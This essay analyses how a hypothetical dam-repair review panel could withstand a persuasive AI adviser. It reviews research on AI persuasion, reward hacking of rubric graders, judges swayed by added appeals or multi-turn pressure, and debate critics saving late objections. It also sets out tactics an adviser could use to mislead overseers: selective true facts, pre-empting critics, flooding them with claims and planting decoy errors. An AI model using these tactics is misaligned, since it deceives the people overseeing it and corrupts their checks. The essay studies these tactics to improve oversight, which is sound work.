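Labeling a message as AI-generated does little to make it less persuasive. In an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans, policy messages shifted views by almost 10 points whatever the label said about their author, even though most participants believed the labels (Hedrih, 2026, *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing them*).

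An AI label might even do harm in a conversation. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which everyone talked to the same kind of language model, but some thought their partner was human. People who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many thought an AI's position was fixed, so they saw little point in trying to change it. The evidence is mixed, however. Another experiment found that AI conversations persuaded people about equally well whichever partner they thought they had.

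Warning people about a chatbot's purpose reduces its influence more than labeling it as AI. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 UK adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Support rose by 12.6 points with no label and by 13.1 with a prominent AI label. The label added almost no information, since at least 98% of each group knew they had been talking to a chatbot. A third group also saw the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its goal. Their support rose by only 6.3 points, and they reported arguing back more.

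The dam panel is like the people who saw only the AI label. Its members know that an AI wrote the plan, but they may not know whether training rewarded the AI for winning approval. Telling them could help, if anyone knows and is willing to say so. But an adviser that learned to mislead through training may have no written instruction to disclose.

The halved effect also comes from a chatbot that couldn't respond to the warning, because Rauchfleisch and Jungherr deliberately gave it no information about which participants had seen its instructions. A persuader told about the warning could admit its purpose at the start, concede a minor point and try to appear candid. The experiment doesn't show how much of the protection would then remain.

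### From one person to a panel

Almost all of this evidence comes from people who faced a persuader alone, without a rubric, a devil's advocate, or a vote to combine their answers with other people's.

Some rough arithmetic shows why that matters. Among people who began by opposing a policy, 48% of those who talked to AI in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues ended up supporting it. For the human groups, the figure ranged from 24% to 34%. Suppose that all five members of the dam panel start out against a bad plan, and that each changes sides independently at one of these rates:

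| Persuader | One member changes sides | At least three of five do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI | 48% | 46% |
| Most successful human group | 34% | 22% |
| Least successful human group | 24% | 9% |

The majority vote protects well against the weakest human persuaders but gives almost no protection against AI. If an argument that works on one panel member tends to work on the others, the figures for panels move closer to the figures for individuals, and much of the protection against human persuaders disappears.

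These figures are only illustrative. Two civil engineers and a geologist should be harder to persuade about seepage than members of the public are about policy, and some people may cross the midpoint of a scale without any persuasion. A vote to approve a dam repair is also an action with consequences. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier findings that AI's effects on attitudes and behaviour can be unrelated, and that the fact-heavy conversations that shift opinions most do less to produce political action.

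There is therefore good evidence that a capable persuader can find what moves people, especially when someone has already tested messages on similar people. There is much less evidence for the conclusion about protocols, because these experiments left out most of the rules a protocol would add. Studies of AI graders and of manipulated debates before human judges come closer to testing that conclusion.

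## Meeting a rubric without deserving the score

Researchers have attacked rubrics more thoroughly than any other part of a deliberation protocol, because AI developers now use them to train models. For questions without a checkable answer, such as requests for medical advice, a developer writes a list of criteria, an AI grader marks which ones an answer meets, and training makes the model more likely to give high-scoring answers. The model can learn from the scores alone, without seeing the rubric, like the adviser that learns from repeated verdicts.

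A rubric score is a stand-in for quality. The dam panel wants a dam that holds, not a plan that scores 20 out of 30, and the six items are its best guess at what a good repair would look like. The adviser can gain points in three ways without making the dam any safer.

The panel may give the plan credit for an item it doesn't meet. Item 4 calls for monitoring that would reveal a failing repair early. If the plan lists twelve pressure gauges but doesn't say who reads them or which reading should trigger an alarm, a hurried member may still give it 4 points.

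The rubric may omit something that matters. None of the six items compares grouting with rebuilding the damaged section. Adding up the points also lets a plan pass with 0 on the safety margin, since scoring 4 on everything else gives it the 20 points it needs. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes the same problem in AI training, where a model can make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting easier ones. One remedy is to group criteria that must all hold. The panel could get a similar effect by requiring at least 3 points on item 2.

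Finally, the adviser may persuade the panel to give a higher score. It could write that outside experts have confirmed the safety margin, or that the panel accepted the same kind of cost estimate last year. Neither claim gives the members a calculation they can check.

A more careful panel would notice the missing alarm level, but applying the six items more carefully would not lead it to ask a question they don't include.

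### Credit for criteria that an answer doesn't meet

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured grader errors separately from gaps in the rubric. They trained a small language model on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. Let *w_k* be the weight of criterion *k*, negative if the criterion describes a fault, and let *g_k* be 1 if the grader finds that the criterion holds and 0 if not. The reward is

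*R* = [Σ *w_k* *g_k* over merits + Σ |*w_k*| (1 − *g_k*) over faults] / Σ |*w_k*| over all criteria

Suppose a rubric has two merits, with weights of 5 and 3, and one fault with a weight of −2. An answer that has the first merit, lacks the second and avoids the fault earns (5 + 2)/10 = 0.7. If the grader wrongly credits the second merit, the answer earns 1, and training rewards it as much as a perfect answer.

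Mahmoud and colleagues trained one version of the model with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A reference panel of three more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers by the same criteria, but training never used the panel's scores. On answers from the untrained model, the strong grader agreed with the panel on 92% of criteria. The weak grader agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science.

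The exploitation rate measures how much of the apparent progress is undeserved. Every 25 training steps, the researchers collected the criteria that the training grader had newly credited since the previous check. The rate is the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three reference models rejected.

| Training grader | Medicine | Science |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
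| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

These estimates are cautious because a rejection counted only if every reference model agreed. Both sets of scores use the same answers, criteria and formula, so comparing them isolates the grader's mistakes. The weak grader didn't change during training. Its exploitation rate rose because the model's answers changed, which is how a grader moves from its ordinary error rate towards its worst case. In medicine, the rate rose in much the same way for models two and four times as large.

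Results on HealthBench, an outside set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, confirmed that quality had suffered. The model with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model with the strong grader kept nearly all of its gain.

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 undeserved credits into three kinds of failure:

- The grader accepted part of a compound requirement (36%), as when a member credits the gauges without the alarm level.
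- It treated something unstated as if the answer had stated it (35%). On item 5, a member might see a contingency budget and infer that a fallback plan exists.
- It matched too loosely (29%). On item 3, a member might accept concrete dams as comparable to an earth one.

The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. Better graders therefore seem to make the same kinds of mistakes, but less often. AI models also sorted the errors into types, so the exact shares may be inaccurate.

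A simpler experiment shows that graders can give credit to answers that don't meet a criterion. Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, took 1,000 answers that had earned credit and had another model delete whatever met a particular criterion, leaving only general remarks. A careful grader would have withdrawn nearly all the credits, but GPT-4o-mini still awarded 82% of those it had given before the deletion, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini awarded 70%.

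### Gaps that careful grading can't close

Mahmoud and colleagues next asked whether training with the strong grader had produced a better model. The three reference models compared the trained model's medical answers with the untrained model's, once with the rubrics and once without. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. The reversal has to come from the criteria rather than the judges' competence as graders, since the judges and answers were the same both times.

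On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. Its answers nearly tripled in length. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something in the answer, and only 9% was for avoiding faults. This imbalance arises partly because rubric authors can list the facts that belong in a good answer but can't list every way an answer could mislead. The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, which a model can add to almost any answer. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) found the same imbalance and reduced it by rewarding precision as well as coverage. The model then avoided faults better and still included nearly as much of the required content.

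The dam panel's rubric has a similar bias. The adviser can gain points on items 3, 4 and 5 by adding pages about earlier projects, instruments and fallback plans, and no item deducts points for false statements on those pages.

The 78.4% figure probably overstates the problem. The judges "without a rubric" still had to rate five general qualities. They were also told to score an answer with many items and several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one, which favours the untrained model. The experiment therefore compares detailed criteria with general ones.

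The conflict was also less common on HealthBench, where 22.5% of the weight concerns faults. On 33% of prompts, judges with the rubric favoured the trained model while judges without it favoured the untrained one, compared with 70% on the original medical questions. More weight on faults may have helped, but the model also had less chance to exploit HealthBench's criteria because it had not trained on them.

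### Talking the grader round

In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether persuasive wording alone can raise a score. They took problems from six mathematics benchmarks, generated solutions with deliberate errors and asked 14 AI judges to score each solution from 0 to 5. They then added a persuasive sentence to each solution without changing the mathematics. One sentence claimed that an expert had validated the work, and another that the judge had supported this kind of reasoning before.

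The appeal to the judge's past decisions was the most effective, raising one model's average score on one benchmark by 8%. Combining two appeals raised another model's score by as much as 10.6%. Telling a judge to ignore persuasion weakened some appeals but not others. Asking a judge to reason step by step tended to make the appeals more effective, because the judge included the persuasive language in its justification.

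Hwang and colleagues conclude that every judge was vulnerable, but the scores GPT-4o gave rose in 14 of the 42 combinations of appeal and benchmark and fell in the other 28. Claims that most people agreed with the solution lowered its scores on all six benchmarks, while appeals that stressed the persuader's effort raised them on five. A persuader that picks an appeal at random would therefore often hurt its case with GPT-4o, but one that tests its appeals first would stress its effort.

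The effects were also small compared with the judges' ordinary leniency. Before any persuasion, the four judges with detailed results gave these flawed solutions average scores between about 2.6 and 4.4, though some of that may be fair partial credit. The added sentence usually changed the score by a tenth or two of a point. All 14 judges date from 2025 or earlier.

More recent models do worse when the persuader can keep talking. In *Jagged Judges* (2026), researchers at Meta had nine models make judgments, such as whether a reply was unsafe or whether an AI had written a text, and then argued against each verdict for ten turns. Asking again or trivially changing the prompt altered only 2% to 9% of verdicts. When another AI model adapted each challenge to the conversation, 62% to 91% of verdicts changed, depending on the task.

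The most effective scripted opening, a false claim that three independent reviewers disagreed, changed about 27% of verdicts immediately but gained little after the fourth turn. The adaptive persuader changed about 20% on its first turn and kept gaining. By the tenth turn, about half the verdicts were reversed (the higher figures presumably include verdicts that changed and then changed back). A protocol that gives the adviser one reply, like the dam panel's, therefore gives it much less opportunity to change a verdict than an open-ended conversation does.

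About 70% of the verdict changes under adaptive pressure moved away from the correct answer. *Jagged Judges* treats this as evidence that pressure corrupts judgment. But on a yes-or-no task, the figure would also be 70% if the judges started out right 70% of the time and the persuader reversed right and wrong verdicts at the same rate. That would still be a serious weakness, because judges would be no harder to sway when they were right.

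The researchers deliberately chose borderline cases, which makes the scripted challenges look more effective than they would be on ordinary ones. This seems to matter less for the adaptive persuader, which changed 70.3% of verdicts on an unfiltered sample for one task and 69.7% on the borderline cases. Verdicts changed less often when the nine models had agreed from the start. The dam panel could use its private first scores to check for similar agreement. If they split three to two, the panel has more reason to distrust a change of mind after the adviser's reply.

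A model can also learn to persuade a grader without being told to. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports that one model in training increasingly claimed that its answers satisfied the rubric, even when they lacked the derivation the question called for, and the grader could still score such answers highly. By step 600, the grader was giving full marks to all eight of the model's attempts on 41% of the questions, so its scores no longer separated better attempts from worse ones on those questions.

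### How well the repairs work

Stronger graders help most with reducing undeserved credit. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical experiment, they also roughly halved the loss in overall quality, but some loss remained because the rubrics still had gaps. Cost is another obstacle, since a developer has to grade every answer at every step. In *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the more reliable judge cost 20 times as much per word as the one used for training.

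*Rubric Dropout* tries to get more out of a cheap grader. At each training step, the method removes a random 30% to 50% of the criteria and grades every answer to the same question on the rest. The stronger judge then scored the larger model's answers to new questions:

| | Peak score | Average late in training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Science, all criteria | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| Science, about half dropped | 69.8% | 57.4% |
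| Medicine, all criteria | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| Medicine, about half dropped | 31.5% | 30.1% |

Dropout slows the decline but doesn't stop it. In science, the score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. This may be because the training algorithm cancels dropout's average effect. If each criterion has a probability *f* of being dropped, an answer's expected advantage over its rivals is multiplied by 1 − *f*, but the algorithm then rescales the advantages. Only noise remains, with variance *f*(1 − *f*) Σ *w_k*² *δ_k*², where *δ_k* is the gap between the answer's mark on criterion *k* and the average mark for that question.

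The noise is greatest when an answer leads because of one heavily weighted criterion. A model should therefore be slower to learn a trick that satisfies only that criterion, but the trick still raises the score on average. The paper offers this as an unproven intuition.

Stopping training when quality peaked would have preserved more quality than dropout did, if the developer could detect the peak. The training grader's score can't show it, because that score keeps rising. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal based on the model's own probabilities. It takes the answers the model writes when it can see the rubric and measures how likely the model would be to write them without seeing it. In all four main experiments, this signal peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the reference panel's score.

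Dropout is of little use to a panel that judges a single plan. Scoring the dam on three items chosen at random would discard half the information and might leave out the safety margin. Dropout suits overseers who judge many similar cases and want to avoid giving the adviser a fixed set of items to aim for.

Repairing the rubric in advance looks more useful for the dam panel. In *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one AI model writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious defect. For example, if the only criterion is naming the capital of France, an answer that correctly names Paris but puts it in Asia gets full marks. If a separate judge confirms the defect, another model revises the rubric, and the revision is kept only if the bad answer now loses points.

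After up to seven rounds, the repaired rubrics were 77.1% accurate at identifying the better of two answers, compared with 74.0% for the best rival method and 70.1% for rubrics written without any repair. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacker described possible defects instead of writing a defective answer. The dam panel could copy this method by having someone write a bad plan that scores at least 20 before the panel settles on its six items.

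However, the 77.1% comes from ordinary pairs of answers, not answers designed to beat the repaired rubric, so it is closer to a typical error rate than a worst-case one. Training three models against the repaired rubrics provides better evidence, and it gave the best result on 13 of 15 measures. Still, a defect won't be added to the rubric if the confirming judge fails to recognise it.

Fan and Yoon's method, also called MetaRubric, keeps revising the criteria as the model changes. The grader gives each criterion three scores, for whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is there and whether the evidence supports it, and only the lowest score counts. After each stage of training, the method shifts weight towards common errors and clarifies ambiguous criteria. A new wording has to make the grader agree more closely with a reference panel without changing what the criterion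 originally required.

On a test of medical research questions, MetaRubric raised accuracy by 6 to 20 percentage points over standard training with a fixed judge. Its advantage over other training algorithms was smaller. For one model, MetaRubric reached 76.8%, compared with 76.6% for an alternative algorithm.

Fan and Yoon also trained a fresh model on the final rubric alone. It achieved only 5% of the full method's gain on one benchmark and 21% on another, and scored lower on both than a model trained in the standard way. Each configuration had only one training run, but the result suggests that much of the benefit comes from revising the rubric in response to the model's current errors. A panel that publishes its improved rubric and then stops revising it may lose most of that benefit.

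A second reading without the rubric could catch what the criteria leave out. In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) found that a model's total score can rise while some aspects of quality get worse. They used overall preferences between answers to recover qualities missing from the rubric, and this generally produced better answers. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), a test of AI agents on open research problems, the rubric-based grader agreed with experts on all 41 judgments about whether a submission had followed its assigned direction. But the rubrics missed the most criticisms in the papers that experts criticised most.

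An overall impression brings back the shifting standards that rubrics were meant to prevent, and a persuader can influence it too. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, the second reading was informative partly because nobody had trained the model to score well on it. If the adviser starts earning approval through the second reading, it becomes another target. The second reading is probably safer as a warning than as an extra score. If a plan gets 24 points and three members think it's bad, the group should find out why before voting. *SoK* (2026), a survey on grading legal answers, lists combinations of rubrics and overall judgments among the approaches that still need testing.

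Repairs are also hard to compare across papers, because the measured rate of exploitation depends on who checks. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) kept the 45 rubrics, the attacking answers and the scores the same, and changed only the set-up that decided whether an attack had worked. The exploitation rate was 33%, 67% or 76%, depending on the set-up.

### From AI graders to human panels

Gaps in a rubric should carry over most directly to human graders, because they don't depend on who does the grading. A small experiment in *RubricBench* (2026) supports this. Two experienced annotators chose the better of two answers in 100 cases. They were right 92% of the time with rubrics written by people but only 61% of the time, not far above chance, with rubrics generated by a model.

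It's less clear how often people would credit a criterion that an answer doesn't meet. Mahmoud and colleagues' reference models agreed with medical and science experts about as well as such experts tend to agree with each other, though on different questions and answers. So the exploitation rates probably reflect something experts would also object to, but they don't show how often a human grader would make the weak grader's mistakes. An engineer might notice that the gauges have no alarm level, or might miss it on page 60 of a plan three times as long as necessary.

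The evidence on persuading graders to change their scores applies least to people. *Jagged Judges* has no human comparison group, and a civil engineer won't sit through ten rounds of argument about every item. Some of the appeals that Hwang and colleagues used, such as telling the judge that it is a model designed to value logic, would make no sense to a person.

The adviser would also get far less practice. Mahmoud and colleagues' medical experiment went through 12,519 questions five times and drew 16 answers to each question every time, for a total of about a million graded answers, more than any human panel could grade. An adviser could get around this by training against an AI imitation of the panel, as Dezfouli and colleagues did in their choice game. Nobody knows how much of the advantage would survive with engineers applying a rubric. It would depend on how closely the imitation reproduced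 the engineers' blind spots, and publishing the panel's rubric and past scores would make a close imitation easier to build.

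## Answering the devil's advocate before it speaks

A devil's advocate can raise questions that the dam panel's rubric leaves out, such as whether rebuilding would be safer than grouting, and can make it easier for other members to voice doubts.

The adviser submits its written case before the advocate speaks, and may reply afterwards. If it can guess the advocate's objections, it can answer them in advance.

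### Assigned critics and sincere ones

An assigned critic generally seems to be better than none. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), Charles Schwenk's 1990 summary of the research found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who weren't. Fjermestad's *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making* (2019) reviewed 52 studies of devil's advocacy and of dialectical inquiry, in which the critic also has to propose a rival plan. The experiments, mostly on students, favoured devil's advocacy, while case studies in organisations supported dialectical inquiry.

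A critic who sincerely disagrees seems to work better still. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth describes two experiments in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In the first, people sat in groups of four, separated by partitions, and discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should get. Everyone favoured a low sum. The messages that seemed to come from the other three were scripted, and in some groups one of the three argued for a high sum. Some participants believed this was the dissenter's real opinion, while others read the same arguments but knew that the experimenter had asked the dissenter to take that position.

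People who faced the sincere dissenter had more thoughts of their own and considered both sides, while those who faced the devil's advocate had more thoughts defending what they already believed.

The second experiment in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared sincere dissent with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose own view nobody knew, one who openly disagreed with the assigned position and one who openly agreed with it. After eight rounds of scripted discussion about a management problem, participants listed as many solutions as they could. Sincere dissent led to more solutions, and more creative ones, than any of the three advocates. The assignment alone was enough to remove the benefit, even when everyone knew that the advocate believed the argument.

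Neither experiment measured whether anyone reached a correct verdict, and a longer list of ideas won't necessarily protect a panel from a misleading argument. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, studied a problem closer to the dam panel's, the tendency of groups to seek out information that supports their favourite option. They put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. Some groups agreed from the start and others were split, and some of each kind used a devil's advocate. Real disagreement reduced the bias more than devil's advocacy did, apparently because it affected how confident the groups were.

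These findings don't contradict Schwenk's, since he compared an assigned critic with no critic, while the later experiments compared an assigned critic with a sincere dissenter. But they suggest that the dam panel chooses its advocate badly. Drawing lots may give the job to someone who thinks the plan is fine, even though the private first scores already show who has doubts. The panel could instead invite anyone who scored the plan below 20 to explain why, speaking for herself rather than in a role.

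This would often work even against a persuasive adviser. Suppose the adviser has an 80% chance of winning over each member on a bad plan, independently of the others. All five then approve about 33% of the time (0.8⁵), so the panel has at least one sincere doubter the other 67% of the time. The assigned advocate could step in when the first scores are unanimous. The drawback is that doubters would lose the privacy of their first scores, and some might score more cautiously if they knew that.

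### How the adviser gets ahead

The obvious move for the dam adviser is to raise the expected objection and answer it before the devil's advocate speaks. The adviser knows the rubric and the five people who might draw the role, so it can probably guess the first few things the advocate would say.

Persuasion researchers call a message two-sided if it discusses the opposing case. According to O'Keefe (2002), in *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct*, it matters a good deal what a two-sided message does with the objections:

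| Compared with ignoring objections | Studies | Average effect on persuasion (*r*) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raising and refuting them | 42 | .08 |
| Mentioning them without refuting them | 65 | −.05 |

Both effects are small. If half of all listeners are persuaded overall, a correlation of .08 means that speakers persuade 54% of listeners with refutation and 46% without it.

The effects of the two kinds of message roughly cancel out when combined. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, put the average effect across all 107 studies at −.002. They also estimate that the effect in a new study could plausibly fall between −.28 and .27. Some of that range comes from mixing the two kinds of message. But across the 30 design choices they reviewed, accounting for one or two further conditions, such as the type of audience, did little to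 make effects more predictable. So an adviser can't assume that pre-emption will help, and would have to test its drafts on something that resembles the panel.

The adviser can also choose to answer a weak version of the objection. In the 1960s, the psychologist William McGuire proposed that a mild dose of an opposing argument prepares people to resist a stronger dose later, much as a vaccine does. This treatment, called inoculation, usually presents some objections and refutes them. Across 54 tests, inoculated people resisted later persuasion better than people who had read only supporting arguments or nothing at all. They resisted objections that the treatment hadn't covered about as well as those it had refuted.

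That last result suggests the adviser may not need to guess what the advocate will say, because answering any plausible objection could make the panel harder for the advocate to persuade. However, inoculation protects views people already hold, so it should work best on members who liked the plan when they first read it.

A third option is to warn the panel about the critic. The adviser might write that the advocate has to argue for rejection whatever the evidence shows. This warning is hard to forbid because it is true, and Nemeth's experiments suggest that people discount an assigned critic anyway. Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and forearmed*, explain that a warning can make people resist to protect their existing view. But a warning that the coming appeal is highly persuasive can make them agree in advance, so that giving way later hurts their self-esteem less. The adviser would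 therefore do better to call the critic biased than formidable. The warning probably adds less than the refutation does, since the inoculation tests found no significant gain from making people feel more threatened.

Finally, the adviser can give the advocate more claims than she can check. Suppose she has time to check ten and can't tell which ones matter. If one claim hides a serious flaw, she has a 50% chance of checking it in a plan with 20 claims, but only a 5% chance in a plan with 200. The adviser could improve its odds further by leaving in a few small, visible errors for her to find.

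Competitive debaters use large numbers of arguments in a similar way. According to *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a 2026 post by a former competitor, many speakers in American policy debate talk at about 300 words a minute to fit in as many arguments as they can.

### Two objections to the grout plan

Suppose the adviser expects the advocate to say that grout can miss some of the cracks. The adviser raises this objection on page 3 and answers that, after the first injections, crews will drill test holes and inject again wherever water still flows. This is a good answer to a real objection, and an honest engineer would write the same paragraph. O'Keefe treats answering objections as part of arguing responsibly. A rule against answering them in advance would penalise honest advisers and leave the panel worse informed.

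The adviser hopes nobody will question the measurements. All the seepage readings come from two dry years when the reservoir was low. The plan correctly states that the readings cover 24 months, but they don't show how the dam leaks when the reservoir is full.

The head of finance is chosen by lot and has time to press one objection. Before she read page 3, there was a 60% chance she would choose the missed cracks, a 10% chance she would choose the measurements and a 30% chance she would choose something else. If she now drops the cracks and picks from the rest in the same proportions, the chance that she raises the measurements rises from 10% to 25%, and the adviser's answer has helped the panel. If she argues about the cracks regardless, the chance stays at 10%.

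Pre-emption does harm only if it lowers that figure. This could happen if page 3 draws the critic's attention to the cracks when she would otherwise have looked elsewhere, or if the panel takes it as a sign that someone has already dealt with the serious problems and cuts her short. Both are hard to predict from the text of a plan, which is a good reason to change what the critic does rather than what the adviser may write.

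Answering a weak version of an objection is more dangerous because it can lead a sensible critic to cross the objection off her list too early. If the plan mentions that grouting sometimes fails and then cites grouting's good overall record, she may not ask how it has performed on the kind of rock under this dam. So before she drops an objection the adviser has answered, she should put it in its strongest form and check that the answer still works.

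### AI critics in group decisions

An AI devil's advocate can disagree without risking its relationships with colleagues, and it can read 200 claims faster than a person can. Recent experiments have had some encouraging results. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three candidates for a faculty job. Each member held some facts that the others lacked, so a group could identify the best candidate only by pooling what its members knew. An AI facilitator, which didn't know the right answer, summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and played devil's advocate when a consensus seemed to be forming too early. All three members chose the right candidate in 56.5% of the groups with the facilitator, compared with 32.6% of the groups without it.

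The experiment can't show how much of this came from the devil's advocate, because the facilitator did all three jobs. Some of the gain may also reflect agreement more than accuracy. A group counted as correct only if all three members chose the best candidate, and the groups with a facilitator were much more likely to be unanimous. The dam panel needs only three votes out of five, so extra unanimity would help it less.

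The facilitator's method for deciding when to object also looks easy to exploit. After each new message, an AI model rated from 0 to 100 how helpful a summary, a prompt or an objection would be, and the facilitator used the top-rated option if it scored above 70. An objection scored higher when people agreed quickly and nobody had raised objections or critical questions. A persuader could lower that score by raising a minor objection and answering it, and if that worked, the devil's advocate would never speak.

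In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested an AI critic in 12 groups, each with three senior members and one junior member whose bonus depended on the seniors. The critic posted a counterargument after roughly every eight messages. Average satisfaction with the outcome rose from 5.31 to 5.89 on a seven-point scale, but members didn't feel significantly safer speaking up. The researchers didn't measure whether the decisions were better, and satisfaction is a poor substitute because a strategic persuader could leave a panel happy with a bad plan.

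*Amplifying Minority Voices* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) proposes a related design that tries to combine an assigned critic with sincere dissent. Members can send their doubts privately to the AI, which rewords them and presents them to the group as its own. This would let the dam panel use its members' real doubts without exposing anyone's first score. But Nemeth's results suggest a possible drawback, because the group would hear a sincere objection from a source it knows is playing a part. The paper does not test the system on groups.

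In *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration among Novice* (Han and Martelaro, 2026), 45 design students reworked a city website for reporting problems such as potholes. Students who faced an antagonistic AI agent reconsidered more and made more improvements than students who only reflected on their work. So did students who followed written instructions for imagining the objections of residents and city staff, which suggests that much of the benefit doesn't require a live critic.

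In the same experiment, the students could mark the agent's first four objections as useful or not, discard some and steer the next four. That makes sense for a designer who wants help, but in an oversight panel, a similar feature would let the adviser decide which criticisms were pursued.

These experiments show that AI critics can help people who want to get the answer right, much as the older research showed that human devil's advocates can. None of them tested the critic against a persuader who was trying to defeat it.

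### A better-equipped critic

A panel could help its critic by giving her time to prepare in private, her own access to the evidence, a reward for finding faults and the right to speak after the adviser.

Private preparation helps because the adviser can answer in advance only the objections it can predict. The panel could choose its critic before anyone opens the plan and have her write down how a grouting repair might fail before the adviser's case shapes her thinking. An AI critic would lose much of this advantage if the adviser could test its drafts on the same model and see which objections came up.

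Access to evidence probably matters more than preparation time. The head of finance can't learn that the reservoir was low from a document that doesn't mention it, however long she prepares. She needs the original readings, with dates and water levels, and ideally someone who can rerun the simulation for a full reservoir. This would also make it harder to bury her in material, because she could start from the data instead of working through the adviser's claims one by one.

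Paying the critic for finding faults gives her a reason to look hard, but it doesn't make her sincere, and panel members who know about the payment may discount her criticism even more. If she earns a bonus whenever the panel rejects a plan, she becomes a strategic persuader and will attack good plans as readily as bad ones. If she earns a fee per fault, she'll list many trivial ones. It would be better to pay her for serious faults that an independent engineer confirms, although the engineer might miss some of the same problems as the panel.

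AI critics may need this kind of push. David Africa, a former champion debater who commented on *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, relayed a colleague's observation that AI debaters tend to agree too readily. He also warned that training them to argue aggressively might encourage undesirable behaviour elsewhere.

### The critic who saves her best point

Letting the critic speak last stops the adviser from having the final word, but it also lets the critic cheat by holding back her best point until the adviser can no longer answer it. This has already happened with AI models. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* discusses research by Lennie Wells and a colleague, who trained models on a protocol in which one side proposes an answer, the other criticises it and a judge decides. The critics learned to save their most valuable criticism for the final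 turn.

A late objection may be true, but false objections gain more from coming too late for the adviser to answer. Suppose a false objection leads the panel to reject a good plan 60% of the time if it goes unanswered and 20% of the time if the adviser answers it. Suppose also that a true objection leads the panel to reject a bad plan 90% of the time without an answer and 80% with one. Letting the adviser reply then lowers the honest critic's success rate by 10 percentage points and the dishonest critic's by 40.

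Policy debate deals with the problem by splitting each round into two parts. Speakers make their arguments in opening speeches of eight or nine minutes, then argue about them in shorter rebuttals, where they may not introduce new ones. The speaking order also flips halfway through, so that the side with the burden of proof speaks last. In the comments, Ethan Elasky, who works on AI debate, suggested a more flexible rule that requires each argument to appear in a speaker's first speech or respond directly to something new from the other side. The judge has to enforce this rule, which an AI judge could learn to do.

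Elasky also suggested having both sides submit their speeches simultaneously. This removes the advantage of seeing the other side's speech first, but both sides can still save their best arguments for the last round, so simultaneous submission also needs a rule about new arguments.

Another remedy, which Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano proposed in 2020, lets either side give up some of its reward for another round. In the example above, suppose approval is worth 100 points to the adviser, and it must give up 20 for an extra round. If answering the false objection raises the chance of approval by 40 percentage points and answering the true one raises it by only 10, the adviser gains by requesting the round only when the objection is false. The panel can then use the adviser's choice as a clue to whether the objection is true. But this works only if true objections are harder to answer, because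 an adviser that could talk the panel out of either kind equally well would request the extra round both times.

For the dam panel, a ban on new arguments would be too strict. If the critic discovers the night before the vote that the reservoir was low, the members need to know, even if she should have found it a week earlier. They could require her to submit her objections in writing before the meeting, let the adviser answer them and then give her a short rebuttal. If she raises something new in the rebuttal, the panel should postpone the vote until the adviser has replied. That removes most of the benefit of holding back a false objection, though a critic who wants to delay the repair could still misuse the rule.

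## What good rules can achieve when the persuader may only select true facts

The dam adviser that leaves out the low reservoir gives only accurate readings, but it misleads the panel by choosing which facts to show. Economists study this kind of persuasion with models in which the listener announces how she will decide and the speaker then picks the true facts that suit it best. Speakers who can also lie are a harder problem. When lies are ruled out, it is possible to calculate exactly how much a good rule helps against a speaker that knows it.

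### A rule that the speaker knows

*A study in the pragmatics of persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2006) contains an example about an election with ten voters. If a friend who knows everyone's views mentions that three voters support candidate A, you may well take those three as typical. The same fact is much weaker evidence when it comes from someone who wants you to expect A to win, because that person would have picked out three supporters even if the other seven voters opposed A.

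In their model, the speaker knows the true state of the world, *x*, and wants the listener to accept a request. The listener doesn't know *x* and wants to accept only in some states. In each state, the speaker can make any one statement from a set *σ(x)*, and each statement proves what it asserts. A persuasion rule *f* gives the probability *f(s)* that the listener accepts after hearing statement *s*. The speaker knows the rule, so it makes the statement with the best chance of success:

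*α(x)* = the maximum of *f(s)* over all *s* in *σ(x)*

In state *x*, the listener errs with probability *α(x)* if she should reject and 1 − *α(x)* if she should accept. The rule's error probability is the average of these probabilities over all states, weighted by each state's likelihood. This resembles the worst-case error rate, except that the speaker always wants the listener to accept, rather than to make a mistake.

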